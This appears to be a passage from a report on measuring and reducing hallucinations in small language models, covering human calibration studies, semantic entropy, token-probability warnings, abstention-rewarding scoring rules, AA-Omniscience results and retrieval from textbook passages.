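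GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People's confidence was often much higher than that. The researchers call the difference between what a model knows and what people think it knows the calibration gap (UC Irvine, 2025).

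To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of estimates in group b and N is the total number of estimates. Suppose a reader gives 30 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 18 of them (60%) are. The reader gives another 10 answers a 50% chance, and 5 are right. The calibration error is (30/40) × 0.30 + (10/40) × 0, or 0.225. People's calibration errors were much larger than the models'.

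A reader could reduce that error just by being more sceptical of every answer, but being able to tell right answers from wrong ones is more useful. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

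| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The participants did only slightly better than chance, even though each model's internal probabilities contained much better information. The wording of an ordinary explanation did not convey this information. The models are old, but people who read a newer model's explanations still see the text and not the probabilities.

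The participants also relied heavily on the models. In the multiple-choice experiments, they read the model's answer before giving their own, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they could tell that an answer sounded dubious but had little basis for choosing a better one.

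### Engineering students look for mistakes

Readers who know the subject may do much better. After testing GPT-5.1 on mechanics, Deutsch and Oca showed four of its solutions to 38 engineering students at one university. All had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each solution had a multiple-choice answer and a short rationale. Two of the solutions were right and two were wrong, and the students had to accept or reject each one without using AI.

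| Solution | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students were better at catching errors than at recognising correct work. They accepted wrong solutions 7.9% of the time and rejected right ones 21.1% of the time. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the counts and the later discussion support this reading. With only 76 judgements of wrong solutions, the rate of accepting them could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. Both wrong solutions were ones GPT-5.1 had produced in most of its repeated attempts, so they don't represent the full range of its mistakes.

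Students were highly confident in most of their judgements, right or wrong, including several of the six in which they accepted a wrong solution. The more often students used AI, the fewer errors they tended to detect (Spearman's ρ = −0.36, p = 0.025). Those who felt more confident about detecting hallucinations also tended to do worse, though that result could more easily be due to chance (ρ = −0.30, p = 0.066). Weaker students may use AI more, so neither correlation shows that using it makes people less careful. Each student judged only four solutions, so the scores are also a rough measure of skill.

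These students did far better than programmers in a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues, which Deutsch and Oca cite. The programmers missed errors in nearly 40% of the cases they examined and often preferred ChatGPT's explanations for their clarity and professional tone. Non-expert raters preferred confident imitations of ChatGPT for similar reasons. The engineering students probably did better partly because they knew they were looking for errors, and half of the solutions they saw were wrong. A pupil doing homework is less alert to errors than these students were.

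How much a missed error matters depends on how often the model is wrong. The table applies the engineering students' rates to two hypothetical models.

| Share of the model's answers that are wrong | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Share of rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 67% |
| 60% | 13% | 13% |

Most of the answers that a student this sceptical rejected from the better model would be good ones. About one in eight of the answers the student accepted from the weaker model would be wrong, despite the student's skill at catching mistakes. A student who has never studied the topic would probably miss more mistakes.

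### What helps a reader

Prior knowledge appears to make the biggest difference. When people only accept or reject an answer, the AUC is the average of their accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. For the engineering students this is (78.9% + 92.1%) / 2, or 0.86, compared with about 0.59 for the general public in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The questions, models and instructions all differed, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. But the engineering students could solve a mechanics problem themselves and compare results, which people without the training can't do. Scientists also made most of the public corrections of Bard and Galactica.

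Stating uncertainty helps if it matches the model's internal confidence. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with the wording. The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system that uses doubtful wording when its confidence is low and assured wording when it is high. In those ratings, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

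A general disclaimer can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If a notice that a model makes mistakes lowers a reader's confidence in every answer by 20 points, it may improve the reader's calibration. But the answers keep the same order of confidence, so the AUC doesn't change. This applies to nanochat's warnings even when readers see them.

Wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers, but it didn't help them choose the right option more often in the multiple-choice experiments. They could see that an answer was doubtful but still didn't know the correct one. A sign of doubt is useful to a pupil only if the pupil then checks a textbook or asks a teacher.

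How sure an explanation sounds also has to reflect how reliable it is. In one of the researchers' examples, a 1.5-kilogram cart hits a stationary 0.5-kilogram cart and sticks to it, and the model has to say what the two carts then have in common. The correct answer is their velocity. When instructed to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 gave that answer but added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When instructed to sound sure and be brief, it gave the same answer but explained that velocity is "conserved in collisions". Collisions conserve momentum, not velocity, and here the moving cart slows to three quarters of its original speed (1.5/2.0).

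Both explanations contain bad physics, but the study counted only whether the chosen answer was right. A participant who trusted the confident version would have earned credit for good judgement and learned a false rule. The results are therefore better evidence of whether people can judge an answer than of whether they can judge an explanation.

People trusted shorter explanations less, but they were no better at telling which answers were correct. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and those that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence about nine. Across all the models, people trusted the long versions most and the shortest least. The average AUC, which measures how well people's trust separated correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest, a difference that could easily be chance.

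This suggests cutting sentences that only make an answer look thorough, such as true but irrelevant remarks about ultraviolet rays in an answer about the colour of the sky. A chatbot should still give its reasons, because a pupil needs an explanation to learn from and a teacher needs one to find the mistake.

### What to publish with a demonstration

Anyone who posts a model's explanation could add a few lines that give readers what they need to judge it. Here is a made-up example for nanochat.

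> We asked the October 2025 $100 model "Why is the sky blue?" in 40 different wordings, five times each, at a temperature of 0.7. We decided beforehand to show the first answer. A physicist found at least one false claim in 72 of the 200 answers (36%, with a 95% range of 26% to 46%). The project page has all 200 answers with the physicist's marks.

To judge a demonstration, readers need to know how the answer shown was chosen as well as how many were generated. Someone who reports generating 200 answers may have run a careful test or searched for a good screenshot. If the rule for choosing was set in advance, such as always showing the first answer, the screenshot is a fair sample of one. A promoter who prefers to show the best answer can do so honestly by labelling it "best of 200".

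A demonstration should report every setting that could change the result, including the exact model version, any compression, the temperature, and any instructions hidden from the user. If it includes a test score, it should also give the version of the test. When Artificial Analysis updated its test of factual recall in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell, although the models hadn't changed.

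An answer that a model never finishes is a failure. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* lists how often each language model for phones hit its length limit before finishing, which a video of one successful reply would leave out. The posted failures should also include ordinary mistakes, because a few hilarious ones can make a model look either worse than it is or harmlessly silly.

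A report of the error rate should define an error and give a range. "36% of answers contained a false claim" and "8% of claims were false" could describe the same 200 answers, and someone promoting the model would prefer the second. The share of answers with at least one false claim is more useful when a pupil will read the whole explanation.

An advertisement has room only for a short version of this, such as "First of 200 answers; 36% contained an error". The line should be inside the picture, next to the answer, so that anyone who copies the picture also copies the line.

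## Warning signals, reference texts and refusals to answer

A pupil who is warned that 36% of a model's answers contain an error still doesn't know whether the explanation of the blue sky they have just read is one of them. An app could help by measuring how uncertain the model was when it wrote the answer. It could also give the model a textbook passage to work from, or let it decline to answer.

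### What a useful warning needs

If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. But a forecaster who announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would also be calibrated, and the forecast wouldn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Similarly, a model that is right 64% of the time and reports 64% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong.

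A useful warning therefore also has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the AUC measures how well it does this. The model that always reports 64% has an AUC of only 0.5.

Calibration can also change during training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Since people normally use the version that has been through reinforcement learning, a developer should measure calibration on the version that goes into the app.

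### Reading the token probabilities

The easiest warning signal to get is the set of probabilities that the model already computes as it writes. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, these probabilities were a much better guide to whether an answer was correct than readers' own judgement. But the questions in those experiments had short answers, and in a written explanation it's harder to know which probabilities to look at.

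Suppose a model writes a 21-token sentence about blue light and gives 20 of the tokens a probability of 0.9 each. It gives the remaining token, "shorter", only 0.55, with most of the rest going to "longer". The geometric mean of the 21 probabilities is 0.88, compared with 0.90 if "shorter" had also been given 0.9. An app that checks only this average would miss the low probability of "shorter", the word that determines whether the sentence is correct.

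An app that flags every improbable word would give too many warnings. A model might split its probability between "shorter" and "smaller" because both fit, and the app would then flag "shorter" even though both words express the same physics.

The probabilities can also shift for reasons unrelated to physics. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, for the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres a second. The problem also mentioned the laboratory's floor area, which doesn't affect the answer. The model correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the probability it gave to that answer was lower for the largest floor than for the smallest by a factor of 2.8, equivalent to a fall from 0.90 to 0.32.

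They wrote 155 such sets of four problems and used algebra software to prove that the changed detail couldn't affect the correct answer. In 70 of the 140 sets in the main test, changing the detail cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65. The same happened in 32 sets for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, and only 25 sets affected both models. The effect was largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem with a correct torque of 6.928 newton-metres, mentioning 6.9 newton-metres in a separate system cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

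Some of these drops may be unrelated to uncertainty about the physics. The researchers measured the probability of one exact way of writing the answer, so it would also drop if the model became more likely to round 6.928 to 6.9. In the main test, all five sets that restated a quantity in different units caused a large drop, perhaps because the model became more likely to answer in those units. Whatever the cause, a low probability could trigger a warning in an app about a correct answer.

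Mishra and colleagues could partly predict which sets would shift Qwen's confidence. They trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden state, the numbers inside it partway through its calculation, recorded before the model wrote anything. This classifier reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for one that used the spread of the model's next-token probabilities. Neither classifier was predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong.

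### Ten answers about the sky

Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The app has to compare their meanings, because two correct explanations rarely use the same words. Semantic entropy, a method Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, compares answers by meaning.

The app samples ten answers at a temperature above zero. A second program, usually another language model, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The app then works out what share of the answers is in each group and calculates

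semantic entropy = −Σ P(g) · ln P(g)

where P(g) is the share of answers in group g. The result is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if they all mean different things.

Suppose the question is why air scatters blue light more than red. In six of the ten answers, the explanation is that blue light has a shorter wavelength, though the wording varies ("its waves are smaller", "it has a higher frequency"). In three, the explanation is that its wavelength is longer, and in one, that air absorbs blue light and glows. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. The table compares this made-up model with two others.

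| Model | "Shorter wavelength" | "Longer wavelength" | "Absorbs and glows" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Always right | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The method measures whether a model's answers agree with each other. It correctly flags the unsure model, but it can't distinguish the model that is always right from the one that is always wrong, because a model can repeat a false claim as consistently as a true one.

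Full explanations are harder to group because two paragraphs about the sky can agree on scattering but disagree on wavelength. Comparing one claim at a time gives a clearer result. The grouping program also has to detect that two otherwise identical sentences contradict each other when one says "longer" and the other says "shorter", and small models are poor at finding single wrong words.

Sampling is also slow on a phone. Nanbeige4.2-3B generated 14 tokens a second on an iPhone. At that speed, a 150-token answer takes about 11 seconds and ten take nearly two minutes. Even ten answers may not reveal an error. If a model writes "longer" 20% of the time and "shorter" otherwise, there's an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that all ten answers will contain "shorter".

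### Do wrong answers scatter?

Repeated sampling works best if wrong answers vary more than right ones. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, using ten pretrained models with no chat training. These "small-sized" models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, so even the smallest is well over the limit of 4 billion. The 200 questions covered 100 recurring events in both 2020 and 2022, and each model answered every question 150 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the answers, and its marks matched human ones in 88% of a sample of 1,000.

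The researchers converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. For most questions, the right answers were closer to one another than the wrong ones were, but the two kinds of answer overlapped heavily. The distance between a right answer and a wrong one was on average only 1.13 times the typical distance between two answers of the same kind.

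To separate them, the researchers needed some answers that were already marked. With 30 to 50 marked answers to a question, their program could classify the model's other answers to that question fairly well, and with more it reached 87% accuracy on average. This doesn't help the pupil, who would already need to know why the sky is blue to mark 30 answers about it. It could help a tester who has 200 answers to mark and wants to check only some by hand, although an error rate of 13% is too high to rely on the program alone for the rest.

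Ricco and colleagues argue that models hallucinate mainly because they fail to retrieve knowledge they have. Their evidence is that the same model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. But they studied only questions that the model sometimes got right, and a model guessing from a short list of likely answers would also be right now and then. Their selection also left out questions that the model always got wrong, which are the ones for which sampling gives no warning.

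Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Their semantic entropy would be the highest possible for three answers, so an app could easily warn the user. But the same model's ten wrong counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" were all either two or three, so their semantic entropy can't have been higher than ln 2, or 0.69. That is lower than the 0.90 of the unsure sky model, which was right six times out of ten.

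### A test with confident errors

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared several warning signals on confident errors of this kind. Each of their 2,925 questions asks the model to name a scientist from a description that fits two similar people and a fact that rules one of them out. They also tested separately whether the model could recall the deciding facts.

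They then tested how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones when Llama 3.1 8B took the test.

| Signal | AUC, all questions | AUC, when the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT (another comparison of repeated answers) | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Model's internal state (best of three methods) | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Source texts, one-sided check | 0.81 | 0.72 |
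| Source texts, comparing both candidates | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Semantic entropy did hardly better than chance, because the model often gave the same wrong name with confidence. Checking the answer against full profiles of both scientists caught almost all the errors. Hu and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair, because the profiles contain the information needed to answer the question. Still, the errors were easy to find for a program that had the right text.

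The questions were about people rather than physics, and the researchers chose easily confused pairs. On ordinary questions, where a model's wrong answers vary more, semantic entropy should do better. But asking whether blue light has a longer or shorter wavelength also offers two similar options, and a model that has learned the wrong one may choose it every time.

Rewording the question, as Kim and colleagues did, can catch some of these errors with little extra computation. An app could sample one answer to each of ten wordings instead of ten answers to the same wording. This would still miss a misconception that the model repeats under every wording.

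Comparing both candidates also worked much better than checking only one, and an app could do the same for physics. If the model claims that blue light has a longer wavelength, the app could write the opposite claim and check which of the two a textbook passage supports better. A program that checks only the first claim might accept it because nearly every word in the claim also appears in the passage.

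### "Are you sure?"

A pupil without access to probabilities or repeated samples can still ask the model whether it is sure. Nanochat could write fluent lists of pizza toppings, but when Silberstein asked whether it was sure of its advice, it gave the same polite closing remark twice, probably because chat examples often end with one.

Many pupils would take a model's "Yes, I'm sure" as evidence that its answer is right, but it is evidence only if the model says it less often after wrong answers than after right ones. Suppose a tester challenges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the model withdraws 35 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The AUC is the average of the share of right answers it kept and the share of wrong ones it withdrew, (65% + 40%) / 2, or 0.525, where 0.5 is chance level. A pupil would learn almost nothing from the model's reply, and one who believed every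 withdrawal would reject about a third of the right answers.

A better way to ask a model whether a claim is true is to present the claim in a new conversation, without saying who wrote it, and read the probability the model gives to "true". Mishra and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues that found models can estimate whether their own answers are correct.

The app should also present the opposite claim. A model that accepts both "blue light has a shorter wavelength than red" and "blue light has a longer wavelength than red" is agreeing with whatever it is given. If it accepts only one, it is at least distinguishing between the claims, though it may have accepted the wrong one.

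### Points for not answering

A warning signal is more useful if the model acts on it and declines to answer when its answer is probably wrong. Most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, and a developer who trains a model to score well on them also trains it to guess. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

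They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than the threshold t, so the best policy is to answer above t and decline below it.

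For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives it as 2, which doesn't match its formula and would put the threshold at two thirds.) If a model is 80% likely to be right, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, answering loses an average of 0.6 points, so it should decline.

The rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models would each get 70 of 100 questions right if they answered them all. The first answers every question, and the second declines 40, including all 30 that it would have got wrong. Under ordinary marking, the first wins by 70 points to 60. With t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the first scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20 and the second still scores 60.

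Some school exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers and told candidates about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want tests of language models to do the same, because the right amount of caution depends on the penalty. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model and a bold one can each score best under some penalty, so a ranking partly reflects which model happened to suit the tester's choice.

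The rule can't make a model's confidence accurate. If a model assigns its answers a 90% chance of being right but only 60% are, its confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per answer when t is 0.75, but it actually loses 0.6. Training under the rule could correct this overconfidence, since the model would keep losing points for confident mistakes.

A model can decline to give part of an explanation. If it has high confidence that air scatters blue light more but low confidence about the wavelengths, it could state the scattering claim and leave out the wavelengths. The pupil would get a shorter but correct answer. A tester can reward this by applying the same rule to each claim.

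### How often models admit they don't know

AA-Omniscience, the test of obscure facts on which small models did badly, uses a rule of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to measure both how much a model can recall and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and a refusal scores 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). This is the rule above with t = 0.5, with the scores averaged and put on a scale from −100 to 100.

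The test also has a separate measure called the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The formula leaves out the questions the model got right. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have a right one, which is very different from the share of its answers that are wrong.

In early December 2026, two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a Liquid AI model small enough for a phone, came third at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest overall score, 67, and got 79% of the questions right. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Claude must have got about 12% wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that were answered wrongly, so Claude's was therefore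 about 12/21, or 57%, which is about seven times LFM3-1.7B's.

The table shows how this can happen. The share of wrong answers is the share of right answers minus the overall score. The table also lists the test version, because Artificial Analysis made the test harder in October.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
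| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 1 | 8% | 20% | −12 | 22% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1 | 16% | 69% | −53 | 82% | 81% |
| A program that always declines | either | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | none |

MiniCPM5-2B's hallucination rate of 22% is much lower than Claude's, but Artificial Analysis notes that its score comes from abstaining rather than from accuracy. Most of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about one in eight of Claude's. This share of wrong answers, shown in the last column, matters more to someone who reads only the answers a model gives.

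Its smaller relative MiniCPM5-1B went further, scoring −1 on the older version of the test by declining the vast majority of questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Its hallucination rate was 1%, the lowest listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. These figures imply that it got about 1% of the questions wrong and 1% or fewer right. A program that always declined would have scored 0. Still, many other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters did much worse, scoring between −70 and −89.

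Size clearly doesn't determine whether a model declines to answer. MiniCPM5-1B and Qwen3.5 0.8B have nearly the same number of parameters, but one scored −1 and the other −89. Liquid AI's models differ almost as much. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports a score of −83 for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, so the model must have answered at least 83% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore also at least 83%, compared with 8% for LFM3-1.7B on the newer version of the test.

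Training probably accounts for most of the difference. Liquid AI says it trained another of its models, with 8.3 billion parameters, to abstain from questions it can't answer reliably. Kang and colleagues found that models imitate the responses to unfamiliar questions in their training data, which suggests that this should work for small models too. A developer could ask a model each question many times, find the ones it never gets right, and train it to answer those with "I don't know".

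Nanochat's chat training has nothing like this, because its examples teach it to answer. The larger nanochat model has slightly more parameters than LFM3-1.7B, but Liquid AI pretrained LFM3 on nearly 600 times as much text (22 trillion tokens, according to *Introducing LFM3*, 2026). LFM3 therefore has more knowledge to draw on and, it seems, better training in when not to answer.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still get most of its answers wrong. If LFM3-1.7B gets 5% of the questions right, it gets 7.6% wrong, so about 60% of its answers are wrong. Scores also depend on the penalty for wrong answers. With t = 0.9, a model would lose 9 points for each wrong answer, and Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 12 × 9 = −29, which is worse than if it had declined every question. Claude might have declined more questions if it had been told about such a penalty.

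Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. When it compared 86 models, their scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average.

The results on obscure facts are only a rough guide for the pupil. A model that declines most questions about such facts might still give a confident but wrong explanation of why the sky is blue. It could also decline to answer when it would have been right. A tester should therefore record how often a model declines the sky question as well as how often it answers wrongly.

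### Handing the model a passage

If a model can't be trusted to remember the physics, an app can supply it. In retrieval, the app first divides a trusted source, such as a school textbook, into short passages and converts each one into an embedding. When the pupil asks a question, the app converts that too and looks for the passages whose embeddings are most similar. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

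similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The app puts the most similar passages before the question, so the model can copy the word "shorter" from them into its answer instead of recalling it.

A 500-page textbook with 3,000 characters a page takes up about 1.5 megabytes, far less than a model, so it would fit easily on the phone of a pupil with no signal. Liquid AI recommends its 1.2-billion-parameter model for retrieval but not for tasks that need a lot of knowledge, according to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*.

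The scientist test gives some idea of how much a passage can help. Hu and colleagues also gave it to four much larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, most at two levels of reasoning effort. When the models saw only the two names and the description, their error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors.

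The passages did more than supply facts the models lacked. In 61% of the cases where Claude chose the wrong scientist with low reasoning effort, it could state both deciding facts when asked directly but didn't use them to compare the two people. A small model that can state that blue light has a shorter wavelength and that shorter wavelengths scatter more might also fail to combine those facts. With a passage that states the whole chain, it wouldn't have to.

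Small models may get less out of a passage than these large ones did. Artificial Analysis reports that MiniCPM5-2B scored 59% on a test of reasoning about documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. On a harder test with long professional documents and detailed requirements, it passed 1% of the tasks, and gpt-oss-20b, a much larger model, passed 2%. A short, well-chosen passage is most likely to help a small model, because one paragraph about scattering is far easier to use than a long document.

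### Passages that a model ignores or misreads

Retrieval fails if the app fetches the wrong passage or the model doesn't use the right one properly. Suppose the app finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model uses it correctly in 80% of those cases. Then 72% of the answers will be based on the right passage, and the others will depend on the model's memory or luck.

A model may ignore a passage that conflicts with what usually follows similar words. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions in which the prompt states the condition that decides the answer, but a familiar association suggests a different answer. In one, a company's payroll office scans receipts, while the toll agency needs the original for a refund. Asked what to submit to payroll, one model answered with the original, though a copy would do. Claude got 16% of the questions wrong, Gemini 4%, GPT 9% and DeepSeek's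 chat model 36%. If large models miss a condition in a prompt of a few sentences, small ones are likely to miss it too.

Hu and colleagues explain such errors by how often each association appeared in pretraining. Their mathematical model shows that a frequent association can outweigh the correct one, but it assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two, so it can't establish that language models neglect the prompt. They also couldn't see the models' training text to check how often each association appeared. Fame is the most obvious sign of frequency, but the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

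A question about Mars would be a good test of whether a small model uses the passage it is given. Fine dust makes the Martian sky yellowish brown by day and bluish around the setting Sun, roughly the reverse of the colours on Earth. A tester could supply a paragraph that explains this and ask what colour a Martian sunset is. A model that answers "red, because the blue light has scattered away" has repeated the explanation for sunsets on Earth instead of using the paragraph.

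Numbers in a passage are another risk. Mishra and colleagues found that an irrelevant number close to the right answer could greatly reduce a model's confidence in that answer, though many answers stayed correct and the models they tested had more than 4 billion parameters. Textbook sections often contain worked examples with several quantities, so an app would still do better to fetch only the paragraph that answers the question.

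Comparing the finished answer with the passage is also worthwhile. This made Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes about scientists easy to detect and, unlike sampling, it works even when the model is consistently wrong. If the comparison reveals a conflict, the app can withhold the answer and show the pupil the textbook paragraph instead.

A school that needs near certainty on a fixed set of topics could replace the model's own wording with prepared answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. A physics teacher could check 200 explanations for such a database in a few days. But the program couldn't answer pupils' follow-up questions that the teacher hadn't foreseen.

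All of this depends on the quality of the source. Thorne and colleagues showed in 2026 that models told to favour fringe physics papers gave convincing answers that contradicted the scientific consensus. Those answers would have passed a comparison with the supplied papers, because it only tests whether an answer agrees with its source, not whether it is true. An app that takes its passages from the open web could have the same problem, since it is easy to find false claims there, such as that the sky gets its colour from the sea.
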